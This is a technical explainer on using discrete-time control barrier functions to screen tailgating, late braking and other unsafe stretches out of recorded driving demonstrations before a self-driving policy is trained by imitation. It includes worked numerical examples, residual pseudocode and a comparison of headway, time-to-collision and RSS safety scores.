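# Screening unsafe driving demonstrations with control barrier functions

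## Unsafe demonstrations and the idea of a barrier function

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function used in control theory to keep a machine, such as a car or a walking robot, within a set of states that its designers regard as safe. It assigns a number to every state, and an inequality limits how fast that number may fall as the machine approaches danger. Engineers normally apply the inequality while the machine is moving, to correct a risky command before it takes effect. They can also use it to grade past driving, which makes it a candidate for screening the recordings that self-driving systems learn from. Those recordings include tailgating, late braking and near misses as well as competent driving.

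### Copying recorded drivers

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of driving, by a human or by a planning program, that serves as an example for a driving policy to copy. The policy is the program that turns observations (camera images, say, or the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles) into an action or a planned path. Behaviour cloning trains it by ordinary supervised learning. Given recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, training looks for the policy π that minimises

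Σᵢ L(π(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where the loss L measures how far the policy's action lies from the recorded one. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, credit behaviour cloning with making good use of data early in training, and list among its weaknesses that the demonstrations are often noisy and may contain suboptimal driving.

The imitation loss has no term for the consequences of an action. If a recorded driver follows a lorry at a distance of half a second, training treats a policy's preference for a two-second gap as an error and pushes the policy towards the shorter gap. This kind of training assumes that the demonstrations are worth imitating, as *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, points out. The policy also cannot learn from the log what earlier braking would have achieved, because each logged scene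 contains only one realised future, even where several actions would have been valid (*DriveZero*, 2026).

A cloned policy also suffers from covariate shift, meaning that it drifts into states its training data did not cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gave the standard account. After one mistake, the learner may face observations the expert never met, which leads to more mistakes, and the errors compound. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), because a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it. The 2010 paper's remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner drives and the expert says what to do in the states it reaches. This can't be done with only a fixed archive of human driving, because there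 is no expert to ask.

Covariate shift complicates the case for screening. A policy that has learned to follow closely has little room to recover from its own errors, which is a reason to remove tailgating from its examples. But the risky stretches of a log also show drivers recovering from trouble, and *SAFER* (2026) notes that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections. A filter that removed every risky moment could leave the policy with no examples of recovery.

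### What is wrong in real driving logs

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found speeding in over 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a benchmark with more than 1,300 hours of expert driving from four cities. Some scenes also had critically low times to collision (the time left before impact if both vehicles hold their speeds). In one scene where the recorded driver broke the speed limit, two planners trained only on expert recordings broke it too. One scene can't show how often this happens, but another comparison in the paper also suggests that planners learn speeding from the recordings. The paper's own planner scored 96.57 out of 100 for keeping to speed limits when trained by imitation alone, and 99.45 after fine-tuning with explicit driving rules as rewards.

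Short gaps are more common still. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) analysed drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and found that 31% of them came within 0.9 seconds of the vehicle ahead at least once, a distance that German law treats as endangering. It also concluded that most moments that look critical on gap or time to collision alone are fairly normal driving, such as a lane change or a queue bunching up and spreading out. A short gap is therefore only a reason to look closer. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) used the same recordings to compare 1,024 episodes with a tailgater behind the driver against 465 without one, and found that the tailgated drivers left less room in front.

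Late braking is harder to count. The closest large dataset comes from SHRP 2, a US study that followed ordinary drivers over 34.5 million miles. An algorithm searched the data for harsh accelerations, swerves and similar signs, and reviewers then watched the video. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports about 7,000 verified near-crashes that required an evasive manoeuvre, or roughly one per 5,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet's archive would contain many near-crashes even though each driver rarely has one.

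Some apparent violations come from faulty labels. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of traffic-signal states were missing or unknown in that dataset, a widely used collection of short traffic recordings. The paper's automatic correction cut the apparent rate of red-light running from 15.7% to 2.9%. The method infers the signals partly from how vehicles move and aims for a result in which most of them obey, so the lower figure is not an independent measurement. Even so, a filter that relied on the raw labels would discard much lawful driving. *Nocturne* (2022), a simulation benchmark built on recorded traffic, reports a similar problem with maps, where labelling errors make about 3% of vehicles appear to cross an impassable road edge.

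Processing can also make a log look safer than the driving was. Waymo's published tracks come from software that smooths each vehicle's path using past and future frames. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared these tracks with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that the dataset under-represents short headways and abrupt braking. They note that changes in the taxis' software may explain part of the gap, because the video dates from 2023 and the dataset from before 2021.

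### Why a collision check finds so little

Searching expert driving logs for collisions, the obvious way to find bad driving, returns few hits, and many of those are false. *trajdata* (2023), a common software interface to many trajectory datasets, found that virtually all the recorded movement was free of collisions. When the boxes drawn around two vehicles did overlap, the cause was usually an error in the boxes.

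A near miss involves no overlap, so a check for overlap passes a car that stops ten centimetres from the bumper ahead just as it passes one that stops ten metres away. Time to collision distinguishes the two cases, but it has no natural cut-off. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, reports no consensus on which values signal danger unless they are very low, because many events below 1.5 seconds end harmlessly.

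Current methods of choosing training data do not obviously help to screen out unsafe demonstrations. *PAD* (2026) lists rarity, coverage and difficulty as the usual criteria, and a near miss is likely to rate well on rarity and difficulty. The survey by Xu and colleagues proposes a value score for scenes that adds together terms for physical risk, the model's uncertainty and novelty. A more dangerous scene therefore gets a higher score, whether the driver caused the danger or handled it well. Screening needs a measure that depends on what the driver did with the available safety margin.

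### A safety score for one car and one obstacle

A car is driving on a straight road toward a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the gap d to the obstacle and the car's speed v. A safety score h is a number computed from the state, meant to be zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The safe set is all states with h ≥ 0.

Using the gap as the score, h = d, fails because the score can be positive when a crash is already unavoidable. A car that can brake at up to b = 8 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 5 metres, the score is still positive, so the car is in the safe set, but it will leave that set whatever the driver does.

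What this safe set lacks is forward invariance, the property that a system starting in a set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety in exactly these terms: a controlled system is safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. Subtracting the braking distance repairs the score:

h = d − v²/(2b).

A score of zero now means that if the driver brakes fully right away, the car stops just at the obstacle. From every state with h ≥ 0, the driver has at least one way to stay in the set, but may not take it.

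### The barrier inequality

Write ḣ for the rate at which the score changes over time. It depends on the state x and on the action u, which for the car is its acceleration a (negative when braking). The score h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The inequality allows the score h to fall, but no faster than a limit α(h) that depends on its current value. The function α belongs to class K, meaning that it is continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. The limit is therefore larger far inside the safe set, shrinks as the score falls, and reaches zero at the boundary, where the score may not fall any further. With the simplest choice, α(h) = κh for some positive constant κ, a system that starts in the safe set and obeys the inequality keeps its score at or above h(0)·e^(−κt), which decays towards zero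 without crossing it.

For the car, differentiating the score gives ḣ = −v(1 + a/b). With κ = 1 per second, a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 35 metres, the score is 35 − 25 = 10 metres. It may fall by at most 10 metres per second, so the inequality becomes a ≤ −4 m/s², and the driver must already be braking at at least half strength. If the driver brakes at only 2 m/s², the score falls by 15 metres per second, which violates the inequality. If that driver brakes fully 0.3 seconds later, the car still stops about 5.6 metres short of the obstacle. The recording therefore passes a collision check, but checking the barrier inequality identifies when the braking was too weak.

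Earlier versions of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, judged this too restrictive away from the boundary and adopted the form above. In the car example, only full braking stops this particular score from falling, so the old condition would require a moving car to brake as hard as it can even with the obstacle a kilometre away. With κ = 1, the car may hold 20 m/s until the gap has shrunk to 45 metres.

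A theorem guarantees that if h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any sufficiently regular controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. The theorem does not single out one correct α. In the car example, a smaller κ requires earlier and gentler braking and a larger one allows later and harder braking, but both keep the car from hitting the obstacle. The mathematics alone therefore does not determine which value separates careful from careless driving.

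### Correcting an action and grading one

The usual home of a CBF is a runtime filter, a module that corrects a policy's actions while the vehicle drives. At each moment the policy proposes an action u₀, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The filter returns the acceptable action nearest to the proposal. In the example above, if a policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter raises this to 4 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of 5 m/s² unchanged. For many vehicle models the constraint is linear in the action, so finding the nearest acceptable action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for driving. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) ran such a filter on the output of motion planners, including learned ones, at up to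 40 corrections per second in simulation. Their filter guards against leaving the road but does not account for other vehicles.

A data filter tests recorded demonstrations before training. Because the driver has already acted, the filter uses the inequality only to evaluate the action, not to choose a safer one. A runtime filter needs a vehicle model to predict how each possible action would change the score, but a data filter can calculate the change from the recorded next state. That change also includes the effects of other road users' movements, so a poor result may be due to another driver cutting in.

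Using the inequality to grade recordings also loses the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee applies to a controller that satisfies the inequality at every state it reaches, but a recording can show only that one drive satisfied it. A policy trained on many such recordings is a new controller and may violate the inequality in unfamiliar states. Passing grades also don't show that h is a CBF, because the definition requires that every state in the safe set have an action that satisfies the inequality, and a recording visits only some of those states.

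### From barrier certificates to learned policies

The underlying mathematics dates from 1942, when Mitio Nagumo proved the condition for a set to be invariant under a system without control inputs. In the notation used here, h must not be decreasing at any point on the set's boundary. His German-language paper is now available in English as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024). Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching introduced barrier certificates, functions whose existence proves that a system cannot reach an unsafe region. Control barrier functions extended the idea from checking a given system to choosing its actions. They first required ḣ ≥ 0. The 2016 paper uses a looser condition and demonstrates it on adaptive cruise control and lane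 keeping.

Researchers have combined barrier functions with learning in several ways. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learned a barrier function from safe trajectories, such as those of a human driver. Their method assumes that the expert drove safely, whereas a data filter has to determine whether that is true. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) added barrier constraints to the training loss of a policy that copies recorded motorway drivers, and *CBF-RL* (2025) applied the safety filter during reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recovered barrier functions from unlabelled expert observations.

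Screening an archive starts with the test. Recordings consist of separate frames, so the inequality takes a discrete-time form that compares the score in one frame with the score in the next. The score must suit real traffic, which has many moving road users rather than one obstacle. It may be a certified barrier function, which has been proven to be a valid CBF for stated vehicle dynamics, action limits and assumptions about other road users. More often it is a heuristic safety score, such as distance or time to collision, used without such a proof because nothing better is practical in most data pipelines. Someone must then set the threshold at which a step counts as unsafe, and decide whether to delete, trim, reweight or correct the stretches that fail. The last task is to train a policy on the result and check how it drives.

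## Testing a recorded step with the discrete-time condition

The test for separate frames is based on *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017), which extended control barrier functions from continuous to discrete time. The paper applied the result to a two-legged walking robot navigating among moving obstacles.

### From a rate to a step

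Number the frames k = 0, 1, 2, … and write h(k) for the score in frame k. The change h(k+1) − h(k) takes the place of the rate ḣ, and a fixed share γ of the current score takes the place of the limit α(h):

h(k+1) − h(k) ≥ −γ·h(k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Adding h(k) to both sides gives the discrete-time condition:

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(k).

The decay rate γ is the largest fraction of its score that the vehicle may lose in one step. With γ = 0.1, a score of 20 may fall no lower than 18.

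Suppose that every step meets the condition. Then h(1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(0), and h(2) ≥ (1 − γ)h(1) ≥ (1 − γ)²h(0). Repeating the argument k times gives

h(k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k·h(0).

If h(0) is zero or more, the right-hand side shrinks but never becomes negative, so the vehicle is in the safe set at every frame. Xu and Alrifaee (2025), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, derive this bound and present it alongside the exponential decay that the continuous inequality allows. The upper limit on γ is necessary because with γ = 1.2, a score of 10 could drop to −2 in a single permitted step.

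A more general form replaces γ·h with a class K function α(h), so the permitted share can vary with the score. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and requires α(h) to stay below h, again so that no permitted step can end below zero. A constant share has the advantage of leaving only one number to choose.

The score h is a discrete-time CBF if, at every state in the safe set, some available action leads to a next state that meets the condition. Finding that action while the machine moves can be harder than in continuous time. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the search becomes a nonlinear program, rather than the quadratic program used in continuous time. A data filter does not search for an action, so it avoids this difficulty.

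### Reading both states from the log

Since the log already contains the next state, a data filter computes the score in both frames and takes the difference between the actual next score and the lowest one allowed:

r(k) = h(k+1) − (1 − γ)·h(k).

This is the residual, and the step fails if it is negative. Computing it does not require an equation of motion. Sayar and colleagues distinguish the exact next state, which follows from the vehicle's motion over the whole interval, from the common Euler approximation, whose one-step error grows with the square of the interval. The log records the result of the real motion, so the residual has no such approximation error, but it does include any error in the measured positions.

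In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) use the same property to learn a barrier function from recorded pairs of successive states. Their method needs the vehicle dynamics only later, when a runtime filter corrects actions. They also point out that a barrier learned from the demonstrated actions alone reflects the behaviour of whoever produced the data and does not account for better actions that were available.

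A residual is similarly limited. A passing step proves that the state had at least one acceptable outcome, the recorded one, but a failing step does not prove that the driver had a better option. Another car may have cut in, or the score may not be a valid CBF at that state. Comparing the driver's options would require a score that depends on the action as well as the state.

Take a log with scores 20, 18.5, 16, 14.8 and 14.5, and let γ = 0.1.

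| Step | Score before | Score after | Lowest passing score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.5 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 16 | 16.65 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 16 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 13.32 | 1.18 |

Only the second step fails, because the score fell by 2.5 and the condition allows a drop of at most 1.85. The fourth step has the best residual even though it ends at the lowest score in the clip, so the test does not measure closeness to danger.

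The four steps lose 7.5%, 13.5%, 7.5% and 2% of the score, so the whole clip would pass with a γ of 0.14. Storing these percentages lets an engineer try other values of γ without recomputing them.

Testing each step is stricter than checking each score against the bound (1 − γ)^k·h(0), computed from the first frame. With γ = 0.1 and scores of 20, 22 and 19, the second step fails with a residual of −0.8, although 19 is well above the bound of 16.2. A driver who gains some margin and then gives it up quickly will fail the test.

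### Steps that start outside the safe set

Now suppose the score rises from −2 to −1.5. The residual is −1.5 − 0.9 × (−2) = 0.3, so the step passes. A rule requiring every score to be zero or more would reject it.

When the score is negative, the condition requires the violation to shrink by at least the fraction γ. A rise from −2 to −1.9 is too slow and fails with a residual of −0.1. Tayal and colleagues note that, in continuous time, a system that obeys the inequality outside the safe set converges back towards that set.

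A driver outside the safe set can pass every step and still return slowly. With γ = 0.1, a score that starts at −2 may still be about −0.2 after 22 steps, which is more than two seconds at ten frames per second. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) adds a positive constant δ to the required next score. A negative score must then rise by more than δ at each step, so the system returns to the safe set in a finite number of steps.

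Any step that takes the score from zero or more to below zero has a negative residual, whatever the value of γ, so the test fails the step that led into danger. It can still pass the steps that led back out, which are the examples of recovery that a cloned policy needs. Liu and Belta (2025), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, object to conditions that only steer a system back after a violation, because in some applications a single failure is catastrophic. This objection has less force for a recording, where the violation has already happened and the remaining question is which steps a policy should copy.

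With γ = 1, the residual is h(k+1), so a step passes if the next score is zero or more. The recovery from −2 to −1.5 therefore fails. Raising γ makes the test more lenient inside the safe set but stricter outside it.

### What the test adds to a check for negative scores

Residuals are worth computing even when the log shows that the score stayed positive, because that may be partly due to luck. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary queue too fast, and the queue moves off just in time. The scores might be 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7. All are positive, but with γ = 0.1 the residuals are −1.8, −2.1, −1.4 and 3.4, so the first three steps fail. A policy trained on this clip learns the fast approach and may repeat it in front of a queue that does not move.

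Research on controllers supports the idea that the condition acts early. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) compares it with a minimum-distance constraint in a controller that plans a few steps ahead. The distance constraint has no effect until the robot could reach the obstacle within the planning horizon, while the barrier condition can restrict the approach from further away. Tan and colleagues add that constraints that take effect only at the boundary lead to aggressive manoeuvres with small margins. Neither paper grades human driving, but a driver who ignores an obstacle until the last moment produces the same pattern, and the residuals show it before the score reaches zero.

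Zeng and colleagues also describe a trade-off in choosing γ. A small value keeps the robot further from danger but may leave the controller with no action that satisfies the condition. With a large value, the condition may have no effect. When the condition is used to grade a log, too small a γ means that drivers who had no acceptable option fail, and too large a γ means that nearly everything passes until the score is close to zero.

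Whether the test detects steady tailgating depends entirely on the choice of score. If the score h does not change during a step, the residual is γ·h, which has the same sign as h. A driver who tailgates at a constant distance passes every step when the score is the bare gap, because the gap is positive. If the score subtracts a required following distance that is longer than the gap, the score is negative and the same driver fails every step.

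### Matching γ to the sampling interval

The decay rate is a share per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. Under the continuous inequality with α(h) = κh, the score keeps at least the share e^(−κΔt) over an interval of Δt seconds (many papers write α for the constant κ). Setting this equal to 1 − γ gives

γ = 1 − e^(−κΔt).

For κ = 1 per second, γ is 0.095 at a frame rate of 10 Hz and 0.39 at 2 Hz. An engineer who tunes γ = 0.1 on a 10 Hz log and reuses it at 2 Hz in effect reduces κ from about 1.05 to 0.21 per second, which makes the test five times stricter. Fixing κ and computing γ from the time between frames is safer for an archive that combines several datasets.

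For short intervals, γ is close to κΔt, the approximation used in *CBF-RL*. The approximation gives 0.1 at 10 Hz, where its error is small, and 0.5 at 2 Hz, where it is substantial. *CBF-RL* proves that a controller obeying the continuous inequality also satisfies the geometric bound in a step-by-step simulation, up to an error that vanishes as the step shrinks. The proof covers a simple robot model in which the controller sets the velocity directly. The paper gives 0.01 seconds as a typical step, which is one-fiftieth of the time between frames in a 2 Hz log.

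Matching γ to the interval does not make coarse and fine logs equivalent. Combining two consecutive steps gives the residual

h(k+2) − (1 − γ)²·h(k) = r(k+1) + (1 − γ)·r(k).

If both steps pass, the combined step also passes, but the combined step can pass even if one of them fails. In the example log, keeping every second frame leaves scores of 20, 16 and 14.5 and residuals of −0.2 and 1.54, so the failure is smaller but still visible. Keeping only the first and last frames gives a single residual of 1.38, and the clip passes. A brief, fast approach can go undetected when the same interval also includes gentler driving.

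### Between the frames

Tan and colleagues point out that the discrete-time condition guarantees safety only at the sampling instants, so a demonstration that passes at every recorded step could still be unsafe between frames. Their remedy, the constant δ, relies on a limit to how fast the score can change. If the score can change by at most L per second, a score of at least L·Δt at the end of an interval rules out a negative score during it. For a car closing on an obstacle at up to 20 m/s, with the gap as the score, the margin is 2 metres at 10 Hz and 10 metres at 2 Hz. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) also adds a margin proportional to the interval, in its case to the continuous inequality.

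A log allows a tighter limit, since it contains the score at both ends of the interval. The lowest value the score can have reached in between is

(h(k) + h(k+1) − L·Δt) / 2.

Suppose two vehicles cross paths at a relative speed of 20 m/s, with 4 metres of clearance in each of two consecutive frames. The residual is positive because the clearance did not shrink from one frame to the next. At 2 Hz, however, the formula gives −1 metre, so the recording can't rule out a near miss or even contact between frames. At 10 Hz, it gives 3 metres.

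Another option is to interpolate between recorded positions. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) simulated a small drone flying past fixed obstacles with 0.15 seconds between steps. They measured its clearance both at the sampled positions and along the straight line between successive positions. In one flight under a conventional CBF filter, the smallest clearance was 6.2 cm at the sampled positions and 6.0 cm between them. That difference is negligible, but it could be much larger for fast crossing traffic recorded at 2 Hz. Interpolation takes little enough computation to run on every clip, though it assumes that the vehicles moved smoothly between frames.

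### When the next score does not depend on the current action

Return to the car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² and frames 0.1 seconds apart. Let the score be the bare gap, h = d. A simple position update moves the car at its current speed v and then changes the speed by the current acceleration a:

d(k+1) = d(k) − Δt·v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + Δt·a(k).

The residual is then γ·d(k) − Δt·v(k), which does not include the acceleration a(k). The driver's current action changes the speed in the next frame and the gap only in the frame after that. Liu and Belta define the relative degree of a score as the number of steps before the action first affects it, which is two here.

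With γ = 0.1, the residual at 20 m/s is 0.1·d − 2, so the step passes at any gap above 20 metres and fails at any gap below it, regardless of what the driver does in that frame. But the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 22 metres the step passes although a collision is already unavoidable, and at 19 metres it fails whether the driver brakes as hard as possible or accelerates. An engineer who reads the residual as a grade for the current action will fault the wrong action. Deleting the failing frames could remove the emergency braking from the training data and keep the late approach that made it necessary.

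A real car's position does respond slightly to the current action within the interval. Tan and colleagues show that the exact update contains an extra term, ½·a·Δt², which brings the action back into the one-step condition. The positions in a log include this effect, so the recorded residual does depend on the action, but only slightly. Full braking shortens the distance covered in 0.1 seconds by 4 cm, out of 2 metres. At 2 Hz the reduction would be 1 metre, so a slower log shows the effect of braking more clearly, but it misses whatever happens between frames.

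Including speed in the score removes most of the problem. With the earlier braking-distance score, h = d − v²/(2b), full braking from 20 m/s leaves the score unchanged over the next 0.1 seconds, while coasting lowers it by 2 metres. Autenrieb and colleagues take a similar approach with their drone. Their simulation uses the simple position update, so they add 0.6 seconds times the speed away from the obstacle to the clearance, which makes the next score depend on the current command.

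*PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) keeps a score based on position alone. Its system confines a road vehicle to a permitted area, and the score is the distance to the area's edge, which depends on only two of the seven numbers that describe the vehicle's state. So that the action affects the score, the controller predicts the motion further ahead and applies the barrier condition at the end of the prediction. A log already contains the later frames, so a data filter could also compare scores several frames apart. But those frames also reflect the driver's later actions, so the filter would grade a short stretch of driving instead of a single action.

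### A test over three frames

The high-order discrete-time condition handles a relative degree of two by applying the same test twice. In the form that Liu and Belta give, the first stage is the ordinary residual with a decay rate γ₁:

ψ₁(k) = h(k+1) − (1 − γ₁)·h(k).

The second stage requires that this residual does not itself fall too fast:

ψ₂(k) = ψ₁(k+1) − (1 − γ₂)·ψ₁(k) ≥ 0.

Written out in terms of the score, the condition covers three consecutive frames:

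h(k+2) − (2 − γ₁ − γ₂)·h(k+1) + (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)·h(k) ≥ 0.

If h and ψ₁ are nonnegative at the start and ψ₂ is nonnegative at every step, then ψ₁ stays nonnegative, and so does h. This follows from applying the argument for the geometric bound first to ψ₁ and then to h. A recorded clip can easily fail the starting requirement, because ψ₁ may be negative in the first frame if the clip begins in the middle of a fast approach.

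For the car at 20 m/s, with the bare gap as its score and both decay rates at 0.1, the condition simplifies to a ≤ d − 40, with a in m/s² and d in metres. At a gap of 36 metres, the driver must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The one-step residual there is 1.6 whether or not the driver brakes, but the three-frame value is −0.02 if the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and +0.02 at 6 m/s².

In the example log, the same decay rates give three-frame values of −1.10, 0.985 and 0.82. If the log's score has a relative degree of two, the failing action is the one in the first frame, one frame earlier than the one-step test suggests.

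The car example also shows the method's main weakness, which is its sensitivity to position errors. The two drivers differ by only 4 cm in a quantity computed from three measured positions, so an error of a few centimetres in each position can reverse the result. A score that includes speed is usually better when the log has a reliable speed signal.

Xu and Alrifaee raise a different objection, that the high-order method needs a separate decay function for every stage and that its lower bound also depends on how fast the score was changing at the start. They propose a version with a single decay function, which estimates the next score from its time derivatives up to the first one that the action affects. Their obstacle-avoidance simulation allowed accelerations of up to 1,000 m/s², so it is weak evidence for how the method would work on a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The method is also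 of little use for filtering data, because it estimates a change in score that is already in the log.

Scores for different hazards in one scene can have different relative degrees. A speed-limit score responds to the accelerator by the next frame, while a distance to the road edge responds to steering only later. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that constraints with different relative degrees need separate treatment. A data filter therefore has to set the order of the test separately for each score.

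### Computing the residuals of a clip

The following pseudocode takes the recorded states of a clip, their timestamps, a score function and the rate κ.

```
function clip_residuals(states, times, score, kappa, order):
    n = length(states)
    for k = 0 to n - 1:
        h[k] = score(states[k])

    for k = 0 to n - 2:
        dt      = times[k+1] - times[k]
        keep[k] = exp(-kappa * dt)            # this is 1 - gamma
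        r[k]    = h[k+1] - keep[k] * h[k]     # one-step residual

    if order == 1:
        return h, r

    for k = 0 to n - 3:                       # needs evenly spaced frames
        r2[k] = r[k+1] - keep[k] * r[k]       # three-frame residual
    return h, r, r2
```

With frames 0.1 seconds apart and κ = 1.054 per second, which corresponds to γ = 0.1, the one-step residuals of the example log are 0.5, −0.65, 0.4 and 1.18. Computing γ from the timestamps gives longer steps a larger allowance, so a dropped frame does not cause a false failure. The three-frame version instead needs evenly spaced frames, so a log with gaps has to be resampled or split first. It uses the same decay rate for both stages to limit the number of settings.

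A positive residual can mean either a safe step or a recovery from an unsafe state. Only the sign of the score distinguishes them, so the function returns the scores with the residuals.

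## Choosing a safety score for a driving scene

The residual code accepts any score function, and its results depend heavily on which one an engineer supplies. Traffic researchers have proposed dozens of candidates. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews them, lists filtering recorded data among their uses, and suggests that a first pass may need a measure that over-reports danger. That suits an engineer looking for dangerous scenes to test a vehicle on. The case for over-reporting is weaker when removing scenes from a training set, because every false alarm discards good data.

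### Distance, headway and time to collision

Most candidates grade a pair of vehicles in one lane. The ego vehicle is the one whose driving is under test, and the lead vehicle is the one in front of it. Let d be the gap between their bumpers, v the ego vehicle's speed and w the lead vehicle's speed. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, put three common measures into the form h ≥ 0. Expressed in metres, they are

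distance: h = d − d₀

time headway: h = d − d₀ − T·v

time to collision: h = d − d₀ − T·(v − w),

where d₀ is a fixed margin and T is the required time in seconds. The paper divides the last two by T, but a positive constant factor changes neither the sign of a score nor the sign of a residual.

The distance score does not account for speed. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021), a study of a cruise controller, found that its distance criterion accepted short gaps at high speed. The study therefore added a headway of 0.4 seconds, the shortest in its driving data.

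Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap. Molnar and colleagues point out that it is the strictest of the three scores when d₀ and T are the same. But it ignores the lead vehicle's speed. If a driver at 25 m/s is 50 metres behind a stationary car, a required headway of 1.5 seconds plus a 5-metre margin gives a passing score of +7.5, but a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. Conversely, a driver gets a failing score when a faster car merges just in front and pulls away, even though the gap is already growing.

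Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, d/(v − w). *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits it to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of its kind. The measure assumes constant speeds, so it is infinite whenever the follower is no faster than the lead. A tailgater driving 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed therefore gets the safest possible score.

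*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) examined 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese expressway. In 51.2% of them, the follower was no faster than the lead, so the time to collision was infinite. The study then projected what would happen if the lead braked at 6 m/s² and the follower carried on for one second before braking equally hard. The cars would have collided in 7.6% of the frames with an infinite time to collision. Those collisions are hypothetical and depend on the assumed braking and reaction time, but they show that an infinite time to collision is weak evidence of a safe gap.

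Raw time to collision can also make the residual reject a harmless step. If the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, the time to collision falls from 300 to about 150 seconds. A score that subtracts a required 4 seconds loses about half its value, and the step fails although nothing dangerous has happened. The linear form above loses about 1% and passes. Both forms have the same safe set when d₀ is zero, so scores that agree on which states are safe can still disagree on which steps are acceptable.

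At equal speeds, the linear form stays finite but reduces to d − d₀, so the tailgater counts as safe whenever the gap exceeds the fixed margin d₀. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) avoids infinite values by using the inverse of time to collision, (v − w)/d, and setting it to zero when the vehicles are not on a collision course. The tailgater then scores zero, the safest possible value. The deceleration needed to avoid a crash, which is (v − w)²/(2d) when the lead vehicle holds its speed, is also zero for the tailgater.

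### Braking distance and the RSS distance

The braking-distance score from the opening example, h = d − v²/(2b), detects tailgating at speed, but it treats the lead vehicle as stationary and assumes the driver reacts instantly. At 25 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², it requires a gap of 39 metres behind every vehicle, even one moving just as fast.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a distance that accounts for both the reaction time and the lead's motion. It belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. The required gap is

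d_RSS = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)},

and the score is h = d − d_RSS. Here ρ is the ego driver's response time, a is the hardest acceleration during that time, b is the braking that the ego driver then applies, and B is the hardest braking that the lead may apply. The first two terms are the distance that the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake, in the worst case. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead's stopping distance.

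The formula compares only the two vehicles' final positions. This is enough if b is smaller than B, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this assumption crucial to the proof. The formula also works when b equals B, but it can require too short a gap when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the lead starts braking at 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle holds its speed for a one-second response time before braking at 8 m/s². The formula requires no gap, but the cars come 4 metres closer before the ego vehicle has slowed to the lead's speed.

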